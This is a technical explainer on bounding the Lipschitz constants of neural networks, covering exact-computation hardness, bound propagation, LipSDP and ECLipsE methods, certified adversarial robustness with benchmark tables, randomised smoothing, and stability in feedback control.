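Lowering the confidence level of a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant does not necessarily turn it into an upper bound, though *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) suggests that it does "in some sense". A lower bound at 10% confidence has at least a 10% chance of lying below the true constant, but this does not guarantee a 90% chance of lying above it.

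### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

The weights contain everything needed to compute the exact constant. The difficulty is the number of cases, and one hidden layer is enough to see it. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study networks that do nothing but add up ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ReLU(a₂·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

At any input, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of a₁, …, aₙ. For the vectors (3, 0), (4, 5) and (−5, 2), the longest sum is that of the first two, (7, 5), with length 8.60. Including the third would reduce the length to 7.28. The product of the two layers' norms is 12.73.

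The number of subsets grows from 8 for three vectors to about 10^30 for 100. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Virmaux and Scaman had shown in 2018 that the problem is hard for general ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The newer result covers convex networks, for which finding the steepest slope is still hard even though finding the input with the lowest output is easy.

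Restricting the question to a region doesn't necessarily help either. The same proof covers the unit ball, because a network without bias terms has the same slope all along any ray from the origin, and the ball contains part of every ray.

Having few inputs helps because most subsets of units are then never on together. With 100 units, at most 200 combinations occur for 2 inputs, but about 3 × 10^14 can occur for 12. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also proved, under a standard assumption, that no exact algorithm can avoid this kind of growth, with the dimension in the exponent of the network's size. The exact methods that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists, such as mixed-integer programming, all take exponential time in the worst case.

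Upper bounds take less computation because they don't require determining which combinations occur. They include some that don't, which makes them too high.

### Bound propagation

Restricting inputs to a region can rule out many combinations of units being on or off. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, has a product bound of 2 over all inputs. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first unit is always on, and the second is always off because its input is between −1 and −0.5. Deleting the second unit leaves a single weight of 1 in each layer, which lowers the bound to 1, the true Lipschitz constant.

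Bound propagation can prove a bound over a stated region for a whole network. It starts with the range of each entry of the network's input and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. A ReLU whose input is always positive has slope 1 throughout the region, and one whose input is always negative has slope 0. If the range of its input includes zero, the unit is called unstable, and its slope could be anything from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies these ranges of slopes by the weights, layer by layer, to get a range for every entry of the network's Jacobian.

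For |x| on the region from −0.5 to 1, both units are unstable. The network's slope is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the units, so it lies between −1 and 1 and the bound is still 1. Changing the sign of the second unit's output gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The true slope is now 1 everywhere, but the calculated bound on s₁ + s₂ is 2 because the calculation allows both units to be on at once.

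Splitting the region at 0 solves this, because only the second unit is on from −0.5 to 0 and only the first is on from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1 on both parts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the general procedure, called branch and bound. When a bound is too loose to prove a property, the program either cuts the input region into pieces or treats an unstable unit's two states as separate cases. It repeats this until it has proved the property for every case or found a counterexample. A graphics processor can compute bounds for many cases in parallel, but 50 unstable units can produce as many as 2^50 cases.

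Current tools propagate linear functions of the input instead of plain ranges, which lets some terms cancel. They also often skip the Lipschitz constant and directly bound the gap between two class scores over the region.

Euclidean regions are awkward for methods that use a separate range for each pixel. In 784 dimensions, the smallest box around a ball of radius 0.1 has corners 2.8 from the centre, so it includes many points far outside the ball. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) carries a ball through the layers of networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, multiplying the ball's radius by each layer's constant. Its method, which used no splitting, beat strong verifiers that did and had up to 150 seconds per input.

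### LipSDP

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant over all inputs by considering the units together. It starts from the fact that if a ReLU's input changes by v, its output changes by some z between 0 and v, so z(v − z) is never negative.

The network for |x| shows how this becomes a proof. Let the input change by t, the first unit's output by p and the second's by q. The units' inputs change by t and −t, so p(t − p) and q(−t − q) are both at least 0. The network's output changes by p + q, and multiplying out confirms that

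t² − (p + q)² = 2p(t − p) + 2q(−t − q) + (t − p + q)².

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input does. The product bound is 2, but this proves a bound of 1 for all inputs, without restricting them to a region.

The only clever choice in this proof is the multiplier 2 in front of the first two terms. LipSDP searches automatically for such multipliers, one for each hidden unit, and for the smallest L for which the proof works. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, so standard solvers find the best multipliers efficiently. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), however, LipSDP can't get a bound below 2, because the inequalities allow p = t and q = −t, with both units on, which doesn't happen for any pair of inputs far from zero.

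The matrix has a row for every input entry and every hidden unit, so it grows with depth. ECLipsE, from 2024, splits the problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use doesn't depend on depth, and its running time grows only linearly with depth. A simplified version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small problem with a formula.

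### Adding the region

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine ECLipsE with knowledge of the region, which has to be a ball. At each layer, their method does the following:

1. It bounds how fast each unit's input can change when the network's input changes.
2. It calculates the unit's input at the ball's centre, and adds and subtracts that bound times the ball's radius. This gives a range.
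3. It narrows the limits on the unit's slope to those possible within the range.
4. It chooses the layer's multipliers with a small optimisation problem, and passes on a matrix that summarises the layers so far.

For |x| on the region from 0.5 to 1, the centre is 0.75 and the radius is 0.25. The units' ranges are 0.5 to 1 and −1 to −0.5, so their slopes are exactly 1 and 0.

The accurate version has a separate multiplier for each unit. A second version uses one multiplier per layer, and a third replaces the optimisation with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani compared them with earlier methods on random ReLU networks with 5 inputs. The table shows those with 40 units per layer. The last two rows hold only within a distance of 1 from a chosen input, and the others hold everywhere:

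| Method | Bound, 5 layers | 15 layers | 25 layers | Seconds, 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 24.3 | 1,209 | 24,404 | not given |
| LipSDP | 3.77 | 3.91 | 2.11 | 97.7 |
| ECLipsE | 4.94 | 9.17 | 8.98 | 28.9 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 8.69 | 33.5 | 75.1 | 0.035 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, accurate | 4.57 | 6.21 | 1.32 | 44.1 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, formula | 7.89 | 31.8 | 62.4 | 0.33 |

Even the crudest of these methods improves on the product bound by a factor of more than 300 at 25 layers, and it runs in a few hundredths of a second. LipSDP gives the tightest bounds of the global methods, but it slows down with depth. In Xu and Sivaranjani's timings, going from 10 to 20 layers multiplied its running time by seven, about what one would expect if the time grew as a power of the depth slightly below three. They call the growth exponential, but their timings don't support that.

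LipSDP's bound for all inputs was lower than the accurate local bound on 11 of the 20 networks in this experiment. A network's local Lipschitz constant can't be larger than its global one, so the extra looseness in the local bound must come from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time instead of all together. On other networks the local method gave a much lower bound, for example 0.002 against 7.9 for 25 layers of 60 units. Since a global bound also holds inside any region, someone with enough time can run both methods and keep the smaller result.

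For larger networks, the full LipSDP problem exceeded the one-hour time limit, so Xu and Sivaranjani cut the networks into blocks of 10 layers, ran LipSDP on each block and multiplied the results. For a network with 40 layers of 100 units, this gave a bound of 443, while the local method gave 0.00005 in about the same time. Part of the gap comes from the cutting, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. The rest comes from the region, because these random networks were almost constant near the chosen input, which may not be true of a trained network.

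### Which method suits which network

All these methods give valid upper bounds, apart from rounding errors in the computation. They differ in what they can handle:

| Method | Input entries | Networks | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples and β | A few | Smooth activations, preferably shallow | Distance between samples, and β |
| Exact search | Few inputs help | Small | None |
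| Bound propagation | Thousands | Large | Units that can switch inside the region |
| LipSDP | Hundreds | About 1,400 hidden units in 7 minutes | Combinations of slopes that never occur |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, accurate | Hundreds | About 8,000 hidden units in 24 minutes | The same, and choosing multipliers layer by layer |

Sampling has the advantage that, with enough samples, M + βr gets as close to the true constant as one likes. This holds even if β is a poor bound, because βr shrinks with r. For a controller with two or three inputs and smooth activations, sampling is a good choice and easy to check. For an image classifier it is infeasible, and a proof has to use the weights. If the network is small enough, LipSDP is the first choice for a global bound. A local method is worth the extra computation when the region is small.

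A local bound has to be recomputed around each input. By contrast, Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier with a known global constant needs only one ordinary run of the network to certify an input. The accurate version of the local bound took about 6 seconds for a network with 5 layers of 60 units, so 10,000 test images would take more than 16 hours at that rate. The formula version would take less than 7 minutes.

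### Choosing the region

The region should contain every input the claim has to cover, and as little else as possible. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the region has to contain the whole box of images the attacker could produce, including those that look like static. The training data are a poor guide to the region because they contain only the inputs someone collected. The region should also be convex if the proof only limits the network's slope.

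Smaller regions can give much lower bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani computed bounds for balls of different sizes around one input, in a network with 5 layers of 128 units and a product bound of 67:

| Radius | Accurate version | Formula version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 20.7 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 15.2 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 11.5 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 10.9 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

A bound for a ball cannot be lower than the slope at its centre, which is 0.235 here, so the last value in the middle column is practically exact.

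A region can also be too small to certify an input usefully. A bound over a ball of radius 1/256 can't rule out an adversarial example at a distance of 1/100. Xu and Sivaranjani tried eight radii on a digit classifier they had trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. For the first test digit, the bound over the ball of radius 1/2 was 60, which certified a distance of 0.0115. Over the ball of radius 1/64 the bound was 35, low enough to certify the whole ball, a distance of 0.0156. The ball of radius 1/256 could also be certified in full, but its radius is only 0.0039. Choosing the best radius for each of 20 digits gave an average certified distance of 0.0122, about six times the 0.0020 from the product bound.

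The same experiment shows that some of a gradient penalty's effect can be proved after training. Within a radius of 1/256 around each of the 20 digits, the bounds ranged from 5.5 to 9.7 for the network trained with the penalty, and from 14.6 to 21.1 for one trained without it. At a radius of 1/2, the region was so large that the bound was almost the same for every digit, at 60 with the penalty and 79 without. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods in such cases because they need less computation.

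### Outside the region

A bound proved over a region does not limit the network's slope outside it. In a 30-layer network that Xu and Sivaranjani tested, the bound was 0.009 within 1/25 of the chosen input and 85,000 within 1/5. The network may not be that steep between those two distances, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

Bounds for several nested regions make the change less abrupt. For example, an input to the 5-layer network in the table above may lie 0.3 from the centre. The first 0.2 of the straight line from the centre to this input lies in the ball of radius 1/5, where the slope is at most 1.61, and the remaining 0.1 lies in the ball of radius 1, where the slope is at most 9.18. The output therefore differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 9.18 = 1.24. The larger ball's bound alone would give 2.75. For an input outside all the balls, a global bound can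 cover the part of the line beyond the largest ball.

An engineer can also replace any input outside the region with the nearest point in the region before passing it to the network. If the region is convex, this replacement never increases the Euclidean distance between two inputs, so the replacement and the network together satisfy the regional bound for every input. For a box, the replacement just means clipping each entry to its allowed range.

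Clipping inputs to the region makes the output stable outside it, but not necessarily correct. If a network that computes |x| receives only inputs clipped to the range from 0.5 to 1, the network with clipping has a global Lipschitz bound of 1, but it returns 0.5 instead of 3 for an input of −3.

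## Certifying a classifier against adversarial perturbations

A Lipschitz bound turns a classifier's margin into a certified radius. Suppose a classifier scores its winning class 4.1 and the runner-up 2.7, and its vector of scores has a Lipschitz bound of 1 in Euclidean norms. To change the predicted class, an attacker has to close the gap of 1.4. The smallest change in scores that does this lowers the winner by 0.7 and raises the runner-up by 0.7, a distance of √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99. Because the bound is 1, the input must move at least as far as the scores do, so no perturbation shorter than about 0.99 can change the predicted class.

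In general,

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

To prove this, suppose the input moves a distance δ, the winner's score falls by a and a rival's rises by b. The Lipschitz bound gives a² + b² ≤ (Lδ)². For a fixed a² + b², the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, so the gap between the two scores closes by at most √2 · Lδ. If δ is below the radius, this is less than the runner-up's gap. Every other rival's gap is at least as large, so none can overtake the winner. Brau et al. and Luo et al. state the theorem for other norms too. In the maximum norm, each score can change by Lδ independently, so 2 replaces √2 and the radius in the example is 0.7.

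A sharper version treats each pair of classes separately. Let K be a Lipschitz bound for the network up to its last layer, and let w and w′ be the last layer's rows for two classes. The difference between the two scores then has a Lipschitz constant of at most K‖w − w′‖. If K = 1 and the rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), this bound is 0.63, and a margin of 1.4 gives a radius of 2.21. The general formula gives only 0.74, because the last layer's spectral norm is 1.34. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* proves both versions and uses the sharper one in its experiments.

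### What a certificate covers

Each certificate covers a ball around one input. If L is a valid Lipschitz constant, no perturbation within that ball can change the predicted class, even one that no known attack would find.

The certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within the certified radius, but that label may be wrong. If a network confidently labels a truck as a ship, that prediction can be certified too. The certified radius is also only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. The two are equal only if the margin shrinks at the fastest rate the Lipschitz bound allows all the way to that input.

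Researchers summarise a classifier's robustness in a single figure by fixing a radius and reporting certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified at that radius. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST* that the share of test images on which the network is truly robust lies between this figure and its accuracy under attack. Some robust images may not be certified, and an attack may not find an alteration that would change the network's label.

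Each certificate is a proof about one image, but certified accuracy is measured on a test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a certified accuracy of 73% has a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. This margin applies to new images from the same source. Certificates for images from another camera would be just as valid, but fewer images might be certified, and more of the certificates might be for wrong labels.

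### Training for margin

A large margin does not make a classifier robust if its outputs change quickly with the input. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from that image. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Computing a bound for an ordinary network after training doesn't help much either. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* did this for a small digit classifier and got a median certified radius of 0.012, enough to cover changes of one brightness level (out of 255) in nine pixels. An attack needed a median distance of 0.97 to change the prediction. Most of the gap came from the product bound, which was about 40 times the steepest slope a search found.

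Its remedy is to build the certificate into the loss. During training, it adds √2 · cL to every score except the correct one, where c is the radius the user wants. With the scores 4.1 and 2.7, L = 1 and c = 0.5, the runner-up's score rises to 3.41 and the image still counts as correct. With c = 1 it rises to 4.11, just above the correct score, so the image counts as misclassified. Training can correct this by widening the margin or lowering L. This method raised the median certified radius to 1.02, about 85 times the earlier value. Attack distances were typically 1.72 times the certified radius, or about 1.75, less than twice their earlier value. Most of the improvement therefore came from tightening the bound, and only a small part from making the network harder to attack.

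Fixing L at 1 doesn't remove the need for such a loss. Prach and Lampert's loss for 1-Lipschitz networks subtracts an offset from the correct score, which has the same effect as raising all the others, and divides every score by a temperature t. The temperature determines which images training works on. With two classes, no offset and a margin of m, the loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 1/(1 + e^(m/t)):

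| Temperature | Correct by 1.4 | Wrong by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

At a low temperature, images that are already classified correctly have almost no effect on training, so their margins stay small. A higher temperature gives these images more weight, so training continues to widen their margins but does less to correct mistakes.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the certificate into the network. Its GloRo networks have an extra class that means "not certified". The score of this class is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the top class, if the input moved by the chosen radius ε. In the example, this is 2.7 + √2 · ε. With ε = 0.5 the extra class scores 3.41 and the network answers as usual, but with ε = 1 it scores 4.11 and the network abstains. The extra class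 is never the correct label, so ordinary training trains the network to avoid it. For any two inputs less than 2ε apart, the trained network either gives the same answer or abstains on at least one of them.

The extra class depends on a single rival class at a time, which is inefficient when there are many classes, because lowering one rival's score can let another take its place. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, tracked each image's strongest rival during the first 100 epochs. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the strongest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

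The EMMA loss raises the scores of all the rival classes at once. For each rival, it computes the radius within which the network can currently rule that rival out, limits this radius to between 0 and ε, and raises the rival's score by the most it could gain on the correct class over that distance. If a third class has a score of 1.0 and ε is 1.5, the current radii are 0.99 for the runner-up and 2.19 for the third class, with the latter limited to 1.5. The runner-up's score rises to 4.1, an exact tie with the correct class, and the third class's rises to 3.12. If a rival is already ahead of the correct class, EMMA adds nothing to its score, so training corrects the mistake before it improves robustness. Compared with the best earlier GloRo loss, EMMA raised certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10.

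Lai and colleagues use logit annealing to address a different inefficiency. Their loss gives less weight to images whose margin is already well above the target, so that training can focus on the others. A 1-Lipschitz network can't have large margins everywhere, since its scores can't change quickly between two images of different classes. Brau and colleagues therefore describe these losses as ways of allocating a fixed margin budget.

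### Certified accuracy so far

The highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz networks come mostly from LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026 and trained with the EMMA loss. The table compares it with earlier designs on CIFAR-10. All radii, such as 36/255 (about 0.14) and 108/255 (about 0.42), are Euclidean distances for pixel values between 0 and 1. "Generated" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model.

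| Design | Parameters | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | none | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | none | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | none | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 million | none | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| Block reflector (2025) | 68 million | none | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
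| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | none | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | none | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| Block reflector (2025) | 68 million | generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

At similar size and without extra data, LipNeXt is 0.6 points ahead of the block-reflector network at radius 36/255, which could be chance, and 3.4 points ahead at 108/255. AOL is still the best design without extra data at the largest radius, although it has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. Generated images added 7.7 points at 36/255 for the same block-reflector architecture, more than any recent change of design. With generated images, seven earlier ways of constraining the layers all scored between 76.4% and 78.3%.

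ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is much harder:

| Design | Parameters | Extra data | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Block reflector | 86 million | generated | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

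Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. At 36/255, the block-reflector network with generated data comes within 0.5 points of LipNeXt using less than a twentieth of the parameters, although Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt as 3 points better than earlier work. LipNeXt's improvement at radius 1 is much clearer. For CIFAR-10, they report no radius above 108/255.

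### What a Euclidean radius means per pixel

A certificate with a Euclidean radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 brightness levels to one colour value of an image, or of one level to each of 1,296 values, since √1296 = 36. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, the certificate covers only 36/√3072 ≈ 0.65 of a level per value, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

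On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, a Euclidean radius of 1 covers changes of up to 0.66 of a level in every value, and a radius of 36/255 covers changes of up to 0.09. The attacks on gradient-penalised and adversarially trained networks described earlier could change every value by up to 4 levels, which would take a radius of about 6.1 to cover. The network may well withstand larger per-pixel changes than the certificate guarantees.

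*Lipschitz-Margin Training* acknowledges this weakness. Its median radius of 1.02 on handwritten digits converts to 0.036 per pixel. A slower method that works directly with per-pixel limits had certified a change of 0.1 per pixel on more than 94% of examples with the same architecture.

Using the maximum norm throughout avoids the conversion but can make layer-by-layer bounds very restrictive. Suppose a classifier must tell an all-black image from any image with one white pixel anywhere. The score max(x) − 1/2, where max(x) is the value of the brightest pixel, separates them perfectly, since it is −1/2 on the black image and 1/2 on the others. Its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 1, so it certifies per-pixel changes of up to 1/2.

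If each layer of a ReLU network has a bound of 1 in the maximum norm, and the network separates the black image from all d images with one pixel switched on, at least one of these images has a certified radius of at most 1/(2d). The bound requires the absolute weights feeding each unit to add up to at most 1. Switching on one pixel changes a first-layer unit by at most the absolute value of its weight for that pixel, so the sizes of the changes from switching on each pixel separately add up to at most 1. The same limit holds for later units and the final score, because each takes a weighted sum of earlier units with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. At least one pixel therefore changes the score by at most 1/d. The black image and the image with that pixel switched on have scores on opposite sides of zero, so one of the scores is within 1/(2d) of zero, which limits that image's certified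 radius to 1/(2d).

With 3,072 pixels this limit is 0.00016, compared with the ideal 0.5. The best Euclidean certificate for the same task is also 1/2, which converts to 0.009. The argument applies to any activation that acts on each unit separately with a slope of at most 1. It doesn't apply to sorting, and a network that repeatedly keeps the larger of two entries can compute max(x) exactly.

### The dispute over lost accuracy

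LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 57.0%, while the ordinary Swin transformer in the gradient-penalty experiments reached 84.2%. Researchers disagree about whether the Lipschitz constraint causes the lower accuracy.

In one sense, restricting a network to be 1-Lipschitz doesn't limit its accuracy, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same predictions. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) concludes that 1-Lipschitz networks can classify as well as unconstrained ones. According to the paper, the loss function sets the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and changing the loss's parameters can move a network from maximum robustness to the accuracy of an unconstrained one.

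This is consistent with the results of Chiron and colleagues, who trained networks with different values of L and found that a 1-Lipschitz network was much less accurate than a 32-Lipschitz one. They used the same loss for both, and dividing a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by a temperature of 1/32 has the same effect on the loss as setting L to 32. The difference in accuracy therefore reflects which images the loss acts on, as in the temperature table above. The equivalence holds only during training, because rescaling a finished network's scores leaves every certified radius unchanged.

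They propose choosing L so that the network is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. After each epoch, their method finds the temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divides L by it. L settled at the same number from four different starting values. This is a sensible way to pick one point on the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius, but getting larger radii still requires raising the offset in the loss, which lowers accuracy.

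A classifier can correctly label two images of different classes that are less than 2ε apart, but it can't also be robust within ε of each. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite evidence that many standard datasets have no such pairs at the usual radii, so 100% certified accuracy is possible in principle. Using a global Lipschitz constant doesn't rule this out either. Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier can certify a finite set of images with local constants, another classifier can certify the same images with a global one. The classifier they construct uses a score that is, in essence, the distance to the nearest point halfway between two images of different classes, so the score has the same slope almost everywhere.

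The construction needs the labels in advance, so it doesn't show that a network can learn such a function from examples and apply it to new images. ImageNet also contains mislabelled images and photographs that show several objects, which limit the accuracy of any classifier. A function that is both smooth and accurate may also need far more parameters than one that is only accurate. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which the number of parameters grows by a factor equal to the number of input entries, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

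The experiments suggest that much of the loss at small radii comes from too little data and too small a network. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. With generated images added to the training data, a still larger network improved on every measure and reached 92.7% clean accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%.

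The evidence that more data and larger models help is weaker at larger radii. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, training LipNeXt for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Doubling the model from one billion to two billion parameters recovered only 0.8 of those points and raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points. More data may help here too, but Hu and colleagues didn't train their ImageNet models on generated images.

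### Randomised smoothing and adversarial training

Randomised smoothing also certifies Euclidean balls, but it doesn't need a special architecture. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on each and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common answers have probabilities p and q, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

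where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

This is also a Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over noise smooths out sudden jumps, and Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier. The formula divides the margin between two such scores by 2/σ. The bound is global and comes from the noise, so it doesn't require analysing the weights.

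Nobody can compute p and q exactly, so one has to estimate them from random draws, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%. Hu, Zou and colleagues report that this takes 100,000 runs of the network per image, which is why researchers often certify only 500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Their Lipschitz network certified all 50,000 in under a minute. If all n draws agree, the lower limit on p at error rate α is α^(1/n), so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many draws for the same limit. Their statement that the number of runs grows exponentially as the permitted error rate falls therefore overstates the problem. Certifying larger radii takes much more computation. Even if all 100,000 draws agree, an error rate of 0.1% limits the radius to 3.8σ, and increasing σ makes the images harder to recognise.

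Newer methods need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear version of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Its comparison of earlier methods also shows that smoothing a classifier trained only on clean images isn't enough. On CIFAR-10, for alterations whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5, the earlier methods certified 10% to 13% of images with such a classifier and 56% to 70% with one trained on noisy images.

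Adversarial training gives no certificate, so researchers can only measure the resulting network's robustness under attack. Brau and colleagues report a best result of 74% on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They don't give a norm or radius for that figure, so it can't be compared with the certified accuracies above. Extrapolating from the same work suggests that reaching the expected plateau of about 90% would take around 10^30 operations, a billion times as many.

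| Method | What it establishes for one input | How it can fail | Cost in training | Cost per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | No alteration within the radius changes the label | The value of L is invalid | Constrained layers and a margin loss | One run |
| Randomised smoothing | The same, for the smoothed classifier | An unlucky sample, typically 0.1% of the time | Training on noisy images | About 100,000 runs |
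| Adversarial training | The attacks tried did not succeed | A stronger attack | Attacks on the training images | No certificate |

Hu, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing had certified more of ImageNet than their network did at the same radius. Smoothing is a reasonable choice when there is time for thousands of runs and an occasional false certificate is acceptable. A Lipschitz network suits systems that must certify every input as it arrives. Neither method has an advantage on per-pixel changes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe converted Euclidean certificates as the best that smoothing has achieved for these changes in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*.

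### Other tasks

Zhang and colleagues use the margin argument to detect attacks. Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most ε and changes its label. The new label didn't have the highest score at the original image, so its margin at the altered image can be at most √2 · Lε. If L is a valid global bound, a system that refuses every input with a margin this small catches every successful attack of size at most ε, though it may also refuse many harmless images. A GloRo network abstains by the same rule.

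For ordinary pre-trained classifiers, Zhang and colleagues replace the global bound with a local estimate, so the guarantee holds only where the estimate is large enough. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack they tested within the budget, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks. At ε = 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. That rate fell to 32.2% after adversarial training widened the network's margins.

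The theorem also extends to tasks with many outputs and to other distances. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) certifies networks that assign a class to every pixel. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a method that measures distance by the number of characters or tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, so a certificate guarantees that a given number of edits can't change the label.

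Object detection is harder, because the system has to draw boxes as well as name what is in them. It then discards overlapping boxes, and a small change in score can decide which one survives. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, constrained most of a standard detector but left the part that positions the boxes unconstrained. They offer no certificate and measure robustness only under attack. Their measure is mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The table gives the results for one attack, which tries to spoil the positions of the boxes:

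| Dataset | Attack radius | Detector | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects | 3 | Standard | 78.7 | 2.6 |
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects | 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 33.2 |
| KITTI, road scenes | 1 | Standard | 79.8 | 27.5 |
| KITTI, road scenes | 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 70.4 |
| LARD, runways | 1 | Standard | 95.1 | 1.6 |
| LARD, runways | 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3 |

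The loss on clean images is large for the twenty classes of Pascal VOC and small for the two specialised datasets. Lébé and colleagues also combined a looser version of their detector with adversarial training. At a radius of 5, it did slightly worse than an adversarially trained standard detector on the two attacks used in training (13.2 against 16.8 on one of them). It did better on all four attacks that neither detector was trained on. On an attack designed to change the objects' labels, it scored 53.7 against 38.4.

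## Using bounded networks in control

In a feedback loop, a small error can grow from step to step, whereas a classifier's answer to one image doesn't affect its answer to the next. A controlled machine is stable if it stays close to its target after a small disturbance, and asymptotically stable if it also returns to the target.

### How a steep controller destabilises a loop

Take a machine whose state is a single number x, its deviation from the target. At every step the controller issues a command u, and the machine moves to

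next x = 1.1x + 0.1u.

Without a command, the deviation grows by 10% per step, as a balanced pole leans further if nobody corrects it. The controller u = −kx changes the growth factor to 1.1 − 0.1k. With k = 6 the factor is 0.5, so the deviation halves at every step. With k = 25 the factor is −1.4, so at every step the machine overshoots the target by more than it was off before, and the command changes sign. In a real machine, motor limits usually stop the growth but leave a rapid oscillation called chattering.

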